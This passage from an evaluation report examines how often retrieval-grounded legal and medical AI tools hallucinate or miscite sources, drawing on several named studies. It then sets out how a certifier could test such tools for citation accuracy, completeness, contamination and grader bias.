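In one question, Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding legal term with a different meaning. The search had failed, and the model could hardly have written a good answer from that source.

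Westlaw's tool had better material for a question about the online game Second Life, but misrepresented it. According to its answer, a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game. In the cited passage, the judge was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. A better search engine would not have prevented this error. Judging by the table, better search would have helped Lexis more than Westlaw. The *Casey* answer about abortion shows the problem of sources that no longer apply.

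Some of Westlaw's errors were unusually hard to check because the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. The researchers suspect that it suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law but kept the statements based on them. If so, a lawyer would have no link to follow for the statements most likely to be false.

### What the sellers say

The sellers' claims rest partly on narrower definitions of hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to "nearly zero". Another had defined hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". An answer with one false sentence among nine true ones would not meet that definition, but it would fail the test by Magesh and colleagues. LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the researchers tested the first. The company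 stated that "our promise is not perfection", but repeated its claim about linked citations.

The age of the results is a better reason for caution. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Thomson Reuters has since launched its own language model, according to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters Builds Its Own AI Brain* (2026). The 33% figure is therefore not a reliable error rate for any product on sale today.

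Newer products still make mistakes. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in *United States v. Farris* a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often "cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. When the participant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the case cited did not contain what the tool claimed. Such accounts can't show how common these errors are.

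### The Vals study of October 2025

The scores in Vals AI's *VLAIR* look much better. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, collected 200 research questions and reference answers from a group of law firms. In July 2025 it put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product or person had written them.

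Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, the legal products averaged 80% on accuracy alone, the same as ChatGPT, while the lawyers averaged 71%. On sources, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%.

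Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor errors or omissions could still get two, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct. Suppose one tool gets full marks on 80 questions out of 100 and zero on the rest, and another gets full marks on 40 and two points on each of the other 60. Both score 80%, but the first gives 20 worthless answers, while the second makes small mistakes in up to 60. Under the 2024 study's rules, many of those 60 might count as hallucinations.

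The scoring also favoured long answers. The AI products scored 80% or more on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers scored 18%, largely because they did not explain the exceptions. But the lawyers got full marks on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, because they understood that it concerned securities. The AI products treated it as a question about property or missed the right statute.

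Each question also specified which sources to search, for example California's statutes and cases. The tools therefore did not have to identify the right jurisdiction, which was a frequent source of error in 2024. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

The largest sellers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in Vals AI's study and gave no reason, according to LawSites. A third large seller, vLex, agreed but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for tools like its own. Vals AI lets any seller withdraw before it publishes, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant was its customer. The answers were three months old when the study appeared, and sellers were likely to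 object to that delay, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

### Legal tests published in 2026

A narrower test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance to the tools that the two market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis, sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

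The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. When asked whether Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis's tool missed 71% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. A lawyer would mainly need to check Westlaw's results for laws that do not exist and Lexis's for omissions.

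These scores may be too low, because the answer key, drawn from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers take more than six months to compile, contained errors. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and found that many of its apparent errors were laws the department had missed. On one question, about benefits for unemployed people who start a business, the key omitted five states. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial products, although Lexis's tool had found two of the five missing states. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

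As of October 2026, the best general-purpose models scored about 88.5% on a set of legal reasoning tasks, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Most of those tasks supply the text to be analysed, so they do not test whether a tool can find the right law. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of 23 general-purpose models on civil legal problems. The models explained the law better than they directed people to local help, and met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for such referrals.

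No 2026 study appears to have tested the current versions of CoCounsel and Protégé on open-ended research questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of legal AI research, describes each existing study as a snapshot of particular tools doing particular tasks, in a field that changes faster than researchers publish.

### Medical answers, stage by stage

Medical researchers can build their own retrieval-grounded tools and inspect every step, which outsiders cannot do with Westlaw or Lexis. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts examine 800 answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. For each of 1,924 facts that good answers had to contain, the experts checked whether the search found support, whether the model cited that support, and whether the answer included the fact.

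| Stage | What the experts measured | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Retrieval | Essential facts found in those passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Selection | Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Selection | Essential facts found in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
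| Answer | Factual answers without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answer | Factual answers with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Both models received the same passages, so their retrieval figures are the same. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

When the search found support for a fact and GPT-4o cited it, the model included that fact 66.8% of the time, up from 63.7% without retrieval. When the search found no support, the rate fell from 58.1% to 56.4% for GPT-4o and from 46.7% to 39.4% for the small model. In those cases, the models left out correct information that they had given when working from memory.

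The experts agreed closely on which cited passages were relevant (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on whether statements were factual (0.51). The differences in factuality are therefore less certain than the retrieval results.

Kim and colleagues then improved the tool by having the model reason about each question before the search and by filtering out irrelevant passages. They tested it on 1,278 published clinical cases. Ordinary retrieval had lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, by 5.0 percentage points. With the improved version, GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance. The small model gained 5.0 points, but 36.3% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant, so its higher score did not mean that the evidence behind its answers was reliable.

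### The same models with and without a guideline

Retrieval did far better in a test based on a single document. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without access to its text. The search returned 92% of the needed guideline references in its top five results. With the text, the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%.

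| Model | Hallucinated without retrieval | Hallucinated with retrieval | Gain in accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. Groundedness, which the researchers calculated from the search logs, ranged from 51% to 89% across models. This measure is close to what computer scientists mean by groundedness, which is less strict than the legal meaning.

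A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced the grades in the table. The researchers had wanted to rely on three surgeons who would not know which answers used retrieval, but the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even after software had removed the citations, so they may have favoured the answers that used retrieval. The model's scores closely matched the surgeons' scores, so they could have the same bias.

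*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025), an earlier German study, also found a large benefit from retrieval. It used 85 questions about guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly from memory and 57.6% with retrieval. The best model tested with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.6%. Search failures caused 80% of the wrong answers. For example, the search confused surgery with stents, and the software could not read some of the tables. Only 16% came from faulty reasoning about adequate passages.

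### Why the figures differ

In all of these tests, tools with retrieval still made errors, and in several, many of the errors were traced to the search. The results differ on how much retrieval helps, and in the study by Kim and colleagues it often did harm.

Much of that disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked and the documents searched. Vollmer and colleagues took the correct answers from the same guideline that the tools searched, so a good search almost always led to the answer. Kim and colleagues asked about all of medicine and searched a broad mixture of sources, where the essential facts were often missing or hard to find. Legal research is more like the Kim study, and it is harder still because a passage on the right subject may no longer be law. A hospital tool that searches one current guideline may therefore deserve more confidence than a general research tool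 built on the same model.

Scoring can change an error rate just as much. In the first round of the mouth cancer study, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers that Mistral's model gave without retrieval. In the later round, the automated grader found them in 36%, and the surgeons' overall rate was close to the grader's. The rate also depends on whether it counts statements or whole answers. If each statement has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has about a 60% chance of being entirely true.

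The effect of newer models is harder to isolate. In both medical studies that compared several models with and without retrieval, the stronger models gained less accuracy from it, or lost some. Their training already covered much of what the search could supply, and irrelevant passages could still cause errors. But retrieval sharply reduced GPT-5's hallucinations about the mouth cancer guideline, so a strong model can benefit if the documents contain the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that false citations did not decline consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

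Legal products scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, but nobody can yet tell whether the tools improved, because the 2024 study and the Vals study used different products, questions and scoring rules. Putting the 2024 questions to the current products would give a clearer answer. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions unpublished for future tests, so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training. But they had to type every question into the sellers' own systems in 2024, so the sellers may already have them.

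## What can a certifier verify about a retrieval-grounded tool?

Software can check some properties of a retrieval-grounded tool every time it answers, such as whether a cited case exists. Experts have to check other properties, such as whether the answer is correct, and they can read only a sample of the answers. The table lists the properties from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Property | What the certifier looks for | How far the check can go |
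|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Where users' questions go, who can read them and when the company deletes them | Software can log every transfer, but people have to audit what happens afterwards |
| Source and date of the corpus | A dated list of documents that match the publishers' originals | Every document and every output |
| Existence of citations | A real document behind each citation | Every output |
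| Accuracy of quotations | The quoted words in the cited document | Every output, if the full text is available |
| Support for each claim | A source that backs the statement attached to it | Software on every output, with many mistakes, or experts on a sample |
| Completeness of the search | No important document missing | A sample of questions for which experts have already found the documents |
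| Correctness of the whole answer | An answer that is right and safe to act on | Expert judgement on a sample |

### Data handling and the corpus

Most questions about data handling have factual answers that don't depend on medicine or law. A certifier can read the company's contracts, inspect its settings and log everything the tool sends out. It can also enter a question about an invented client with an unusual name, then look for that name in places where it should not appear. This test can prove that data has leaked, but it provides little evidence that there are no leaks. The certifier can't see what the supplier of the foundation model does with the questions it receives unless the supplier also agrees to an audit.

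The certifier can require a list of every document in the corpus, with its publisher, date and hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Software can recalculate the hashes every night and stamp each answer with the date of the corpus. Someone investigating a bad answer would then know which documents the tool could have searched.

A genuine document can still be out of date. DailyMed, a US government website, is the official public source of drug labels. But the library that runs it does not review labels before publishing them, and the label in use may differ from the latest one the FDA approved (Kan, 2026, *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). In law, the free database CourtListener holds a large collection of US court opinions but does not show whether each is still good law. To check that laws or doses are current, a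 certifier needs another source.

### Citations and quotations

If a tool may cite only documents in its own corpus, software can compare every citation with the index and block any that has no match. It should compare the whole citation. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" looks plausible, and there is a case at that volume and page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Checking citations against an outside database is harder. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had language models with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but fewer than half of its warnings pointed to one. Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found only 62.8%, but about three quarters of its warnings were right.

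Gaps in the database caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A commercial database would have fewer gaps, but the two largest belong to companies whose tools a certifier might have to judge.

Software can check a quotation by searching for its exact words, with some allowance for brackets and omissions. Liu and colleagues made misquotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, and GPT-5 caught 95.2% of them. An exact search would catch all of them if it had the text. But about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references.

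An accurate quotation can still mislead, because the words may come from a dissent or from a passage in which the court describes one side's argument before rejecting it.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of language models on citations from US court opinions and briefs. Verma left some citations correct and changed others to a different case or a different page of the same case. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

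The models often accepted a page because it was on the right subject. In one example, an opinion quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page, citing a sentence about context that was not there. About two thirds of the explanations for such mistakes cited an express statement that was not on the page, so a lawyer who read only the explanation might well believe it.

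In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to notice that a passage with a quotation cited the wrong page, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A simple text search would have caught most of these errors, so a certifier should require that check before relying on a model.

When Verma also told the models to verify the quoted words and the exact claim, they caught more errors but rejected more good citations. The table applies the study's rates for wrong pages in court opinions to a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 50 of which are wrong.

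| Checker | Instructions | Wrong citations caught, out of 50 | Good citations flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Ordinary | 30 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Strict | 37 | 185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 26 | 48 |

Even the most sensitive of these checkers would miss 13 of the 50 bad citations, and a reviewer would have to read 222 warnings to find the other 37. Reading the warnings may still be quicker than checking all 1,000 citations by hand. Newer models may do better, but a certifier would have to measure that before relying on them.

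Human review is also imperfect. Three legal analysts agreed with the study's labels in 84% to 88% of cases, partly because an altered page can support the claim by chance.

Medical researchers rarely check support this closely. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical tools that use retrieval. Only 22 verified individual claims, sentences or sources. Only 12 checked whether citations were correct, and nine tested how the tool handled conflicting evidence. A medical certifier would have few established methods for making these checks.

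### Completeness and correctness

A certifier can tell that a search missed something only if the certifier knows what the search should have found. Developers often report a hit rate, the share of test questions for which a relevant passage appears near the top of the results. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% hit rate for the top five results of a Turkish medical tool. But a search can score a hit by finding the usual dose and still miss the warning for patients with kidney disease.

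A stricter test needs experts to collect all the important documents for each question. Even experts can miss some, as the US Department of Labor's lawyers did in their survey of state unemployment laws. Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose one librarian finds 40 relevant cases, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second librarian found 60% of the first one's cases. If that librarian also found 60% of all relevant cases, there are about 50 in total. Together the two found 46, so about four are missing. The estimate is too low if both librarians tend to overlook the same obscure cases.

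Correctness is the hardest property to verify because an answer can omit something vital, such as a kidney warning, even when every sentence in it is well supported. Checking the tool's citations would not reveal the omission. An expert has to consider what a good answer would have contained, and experts will disagree on some questions.

### How much a clean test proves

Experts can read only a sample of a tool's answers, so the certifier has to estimate the error rate for the rest. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent test questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is just under 5%. A certifier who sees no errors in 300 questions can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors, dividing three by the number of questions gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

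| Test result | What it implies at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No errors in 300 | An error rate below about 1% |
| No errors in 500 | Below about 0.6% |
| One error in 300 | Below about 1.6% |
| 34 errors in 200, or 17% | Between about 12% and 23% |

The certifier also has to decide whether to measure errors per claim or per answer. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 18% of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one error. For 95% of those answers to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to be at most about 0.26%. To show that with 95% confidence, the certifier would have to check about 1,170 independent claims and find no errors.

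These calculations hold only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain, and two models can differ clearly on the test without differing clearly on the wider population. A certificate should state the second figure, because it is usually meant to inform buyers about the wider population.

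The test questions must also be independent. Suppose the 300 questions are 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the tool gets either all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The certifier then has only 30 independent results, so a perfect score shows that the error rate is below about 10%.

The graders must be reliable too. If they notice only 60% of errors, a test in which they find none can only show that the true error rate is below about 1.7%, rather than below 1%.

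The results also apply only to the version the certifier tested, and even careful studies often lag behind the products in use. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that, among randomised trials that named their model, the median trial had studied one released 21 months earlier. Half of those trials did not specify the version.

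### Certifying one claim at a time

The evidence behind a medical answer may support one claim, support another only under certain conditions and contradict a third. Kan built a system that decides separately whether to state each claim. Kan calls this certification, but no authorised body is involved. The system attaches a record of the evidence to each claim, and a certifier could audit those records.

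The system works in four steps:

1. It identifies the type of question, such as one about dosage, pregnancy or drug interactions, and uses templates to list the claims that an answer might make.
2. It compares each claim with every retrieved passage, using shared words and a list of telltale phrases. It scores how far each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or limits it, and keeps the highest score of each kind.
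3. Fixed rules, which differ by type of question, determine whether the tool may state the claim directly, must add conditions, must report a conflict or must leave the claim out.
4. The tool then gives a full answer, gives a partial answer, reports the conflict or declines to answer.

In a test on 319 questions from public medical sources, the system stated 306 critical claims, and all were supported according to the test's labels. Kan calculates that the true rate of unsupported critical claims could be as high as 1.24%. (The shortcut above gives about 1% because it uses a one-sided limit.) The system kept 99.7% of the claims it should have stated, so it did not avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. It chose the right kind of response for 90.0% of the questions. When it stated every available claim instead of selecting among them, 8.8% of its critical claims were unsupported.

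The most serious of the limitations Kan acknowledges is that the labels came from how the dataset was built, not from expert judgement. When reviewers re-examined 100 of the labels, they agreed with 73. In 11 of the 27 disagreements, the label indicated full support but the reviewers found support only under certain conditions. Omitting a condition could be dangerous, for example if a dose is safe only for people with healthy kidneys. Finding zero unsupported claims therefore shows agreement with imperfect labels, and the 1.24% limit does not account for errors in those labels.

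The system may also have relied on shortcuts. A simple rule that used only the source and the type of question, and none of the evidence, chose the right kind of response 93.1% of the time, slightly more than the full system's 90.0%. The system's score is therefore weak evidence that it understands what it reads, though Kan points out that such a rule can't select claims or link them to evidence.

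About three quarters of the test questions drew on source pages that also appeared in the training data. On 78 questions with new sources and new evidence, the system still stated no unsupported critical claims, but it chose the right kind of response only 76.9% of the time. The researcher tested its ability to decline only by removing all the evidence, which is much easier to recognise than a case where several passages are on the right subject but don't answer the question.

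The system also runs after the search, so it cannot detect a document that the search missed. Kan concludes that before being used in practice, the system would need tests with independent sources, expert judgement and real cases in which it should decline.

### Guarantees from calibration

Another method, conformal prediction, can give a certifier a number to put on a certificate. Experts grade the claims in a set of sample answers, and software gives each claim a confidence score. The developer then finds the cut-off score at which deleting every lower-scoring claim would leave, for example, 90% of the sample answers with no false claims. In use, the tool applies the same cut-off to its answers. If new questions resemble the sample, at least about 90% of the tool's answers should be free of false claims.

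The guarantee fails if the new questions or answers differ from those used to set the cut-off. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a small model using a cut-off based on another model's answers. Accuracy sometimes fell below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Some scoring methods did better, but only by deleting many more correct claims.

Retrieval causes further problems. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used this method to select retrieved passages and improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. But they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because it depends on how the developer sets up the search. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a stricter cut-off can't make up for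 an unreliable scoring method. According to *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), less is known about tools that search several times and use each result to plan the next search.

A certificate that relied on this method would therefore have to name the search system, the model and the kinds of question in the sample. It should also state how many correct claims the tool deletes, since a tool could reach almost any accuracy target by deleting nearly all its claims.

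### Leaked questions and repeated attempts

There are few settled rules for testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A secret test is the best protection against models that have seen the questions in training. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on data the developers never see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it begins with models that interpret images and covers quantum science, genomics and public safety videos. NIST plans to add language tasks later, so medical and legal certifiers can copy the programme's design but cannot yet use its tests.

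A tool that searches the web may find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes search results that reveal the benchmark's name, context about the question, or both the question and its answer. A certifier can log every page the tool opens and discard the affected questions. If the tool searches a fixed corpus, the certifier can check that corpus for the test questions beforehand.

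Secret test questions may not stay secret once someone types them into a seller's website. The certifier could avoid this by running the tool on its own computers, but many sellers use foundation models that are available only online. If the certifier can't run the tool itself, it has to replace the questions regularly, which is expensive because experts must write and check each new set.

Repeated attempts can make a weak tool look good even if the questions never leak. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. If its maker can try ten times, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 40%. The maker could also fix only the errors that each failed test revealed. A certifier can limit the number of attempts, report all of them, and tell the maker which broad areas were weak, without revealing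 the questions.

### Unusual questions and changing answers

Test questions often differ from the ones people ask. In November, EconoTimes reported a weakness in directing people to local help. A legal test made up of requests to explain the law would have missed it. The best remedy is to draw questions at random from real use, after removing personal details. A new tool has no users yet, so its certifier would have to start with questions from similar services and test again after release.

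A random sample of questions will contain few about rare dangers. If one question in 500 concerns an overdose, a test of 500 questions will include about one. The certifier therefore needs a separate set of overdose questions with its own score.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 hard questions from real cases and asked models which side should win. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question repeatedly, even with settings adjusted to reduce random variation. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models answered consistently on only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions, some of them medical. Models with nearly identical accuracy could differ widely in consistency,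 so an average accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

The certifier can require a tool to answer every question correctly several times, as in the hypothetical plan for weekly updates. If a tool gets a question wrong one time in five, it has an 80% chance of passing when asked once, about 51% when it must be right all three times and 11% when it must be right all ten. Repetition exposes unstable answers, but the certifier still needs a large set of questions, because ten answers about one drug don't show how the tool handles the others. A tool could also repeat a question internally and decline to answer if the results disagree. That would make it slower and more expensive, and it could still give the same wrong answer every time.

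### Graders that share the tool's mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A grader that would give the same wrong answer as another model will mark that answer correct. The effect was particularly strong when both models came from the same company.

A grader from another company, as the FDA proposes, is therefore a better choice, but it does not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated grader and found that they tended to make the same errors, even when the researchers paid for more advanced versions, so agreement between two graders is weaker evidence than it looks. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes two other common biases, one toward answers from the grader's own model and one toward longer answers.

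The best way to handle the grading software's errors is to measure them on the tool under test. Experts grade a sample of the tool's answers, including enough bad ones, and the certifier compares their grades with the software's. Suppose the software flags 60% of bad answers and 13% of good ones. If it flags 20% of all answers, the true error rate is about (20 − 13) / (60 − 13), or 15%. The certifier can correct the overall rate this way without knowing which answers are wrong. But the correction works only for that software with that tool, so the certifier has to repeat the comparison when either changes.

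Expert answers can also make automated grading safer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested grading software that compared 624 answers with reference answers. The software passed only five wrong answers but failed 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. A certifier could accept answers that match a reference and send the rest to an expert, or to a grader that can check them against independent facts.

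In the review by Zhao and colleagues, only 15 of the 41 medical studies that used language models as graders reported any measures to control bias.

### Sellers that refuse outside tests

All of these methods require access to the product. Independent researchers can do little when a seller refuses access, as Thomson Reuters at first did, but a certifier can withhold a certificate.

A certifier could require sellers to allow automated testing and to let customers publish their own results. It could also buy ordinary accounts without revealing who it is and repeat some of the official test's questions, in case the seller supplied a better version for that test. To stop sellers from hiding bad results, it could announce each test at the start and publish the outcome even if the seller withdraws.

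If certification is voluntary, a seller with a weak product can decline to apply. Buyers would then have to treat the lack of a certificate as a warning, which they are unlikely to do while most products have none.

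## Does the medical model carry over to law?

Much of the medical model would work for legal tools. A certifier could define a tool's intended use, test a fixed version on secret questions and repeat the test after updates. The first difficulty is writing the answer key, because nobody yet knows the right answer to some legal questions.

### Questions with no settled answer

Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI raises one such question, whether a chatbot can practise law. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT did so without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" and so can't practise law. If a certifier put the question to a legal tool, it could not mark either "yes" or "no" as correct.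 It could check whether the tool presents the question as open, gives the best argument on each side and cites real cases, but not whether it correctly predicts who will win, which is what the client most wants to know.

In medicine, later events often show whether a program was right. If it flags a scan for cancer, for example, a biopsy can check the finding. The outcome of a lawsuit is weaker evidence about the legal advice behind it. A client can lose after good advice because the judge disbelieved a witness, and when a case settles, no court rules on the legal question.

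Medicine has some of the same problems. A doctor sees what happened to a patient who had an operation, but not what would have happened without it. Two medical societies can publish conflicting guidelines, and the experts who graded answers for Kim and colleagues agreed only moderately on which statements were factual. Still, a clinical trial can often settle a medical dispute by showing which treatment works better, whereas a court settles a legal dispute by ruling on it, and a higher court or a legislature can change the answer later.

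Many legal tasks have answers that someone can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant made people who review default judgments in debt collection cases faster and more accurate. Written argument is much harder to grade. Hicks reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that in tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks thinks catching such mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. A certifier could therefore assess tools for reviewing default judgments long before it could assess tools for drafting appeals.

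### Fifty states, and laws that change

Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, whether a worker who shouted "I resign" and walked out had really resigned. Its answer began by assuming the worker was in California, although the question didn't name a state. A drug has much the same effect in Ohio as in California, but the rules on eviction, debt and divorce differ.

A national certificate would therefore need thousands of test sets. Bonardi and Branting's six tasks would require 3,000 if all ten areas of law differed by state, but some areas are mainly federal. If two of the ten, such as immigration and bankruptcy, needed only one national version, the total would fall to 2,412. If each set had 300 questions, enough to show an error rate below about 1% when the tool makes no mistakes, the certifier would need about 720,000 questions. Writing and checking them at ten minutes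 each would take 60 lawyers a year.

The certifier could avoid some of that work by testing a few skills only once, such as polite and clear interviewing. But it could not rely on a national average. A tool that is right 99% of the time in 45 states and 79% of the time in the other five averages 97%, which is a poor guide for a tenant in one of those five states.

Correct legal answers also change. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and other documents, amounted to practising law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer, which reversed the correct answer to whether such a program practises law. Medical advice can change suddenly too, as when a regulator withdraws a drug, but one withdrawal usually applies to the whole country. A legal certifier would have to follow every state's legislature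 and courts and, when the law changed, suspend the certificate for the affected subject until it had corrected the test.

Court records for building these tests are also scarce for state courts. Hicks notes that state courts handle the vast majority of cases, but tests like the one on briefs mostly cover federal courts, whose filings are in a single system. The non-profit that runs CourtListener plans to add filings from courts in five states.

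A narrower certificate is more realistic. A tool that helps tenants answer eviction claims in one state would need six test sets, or 1,800 questions, which would take about 300 hours to prepare at the same rate. Some of those questions should omit the state, and the tool should fail if it guesses the state instead of asking.

### Counting errors without a reporting system

Law has no equivalent of the FDA's adverse event reports. The nearest substitutes are collections of court decisions about citations that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known one. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Lexis and Westlaw put warnings on similar decisions, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted in June. A British barrister keeps a UK collection,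 which Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes.

| Collection | Entries | Date of count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | 2,334 | November 2026 | Decisions from dozens of countries, with the best coverage in the United States |
| Lexis warnings | 889 | June 2026 | US decisions |
| Westlaw warnings | 797 | June 2026 | US decisions |
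| Lee's tracker | 100 | October 2026 | UK incidents, including suspected and disputed ones |

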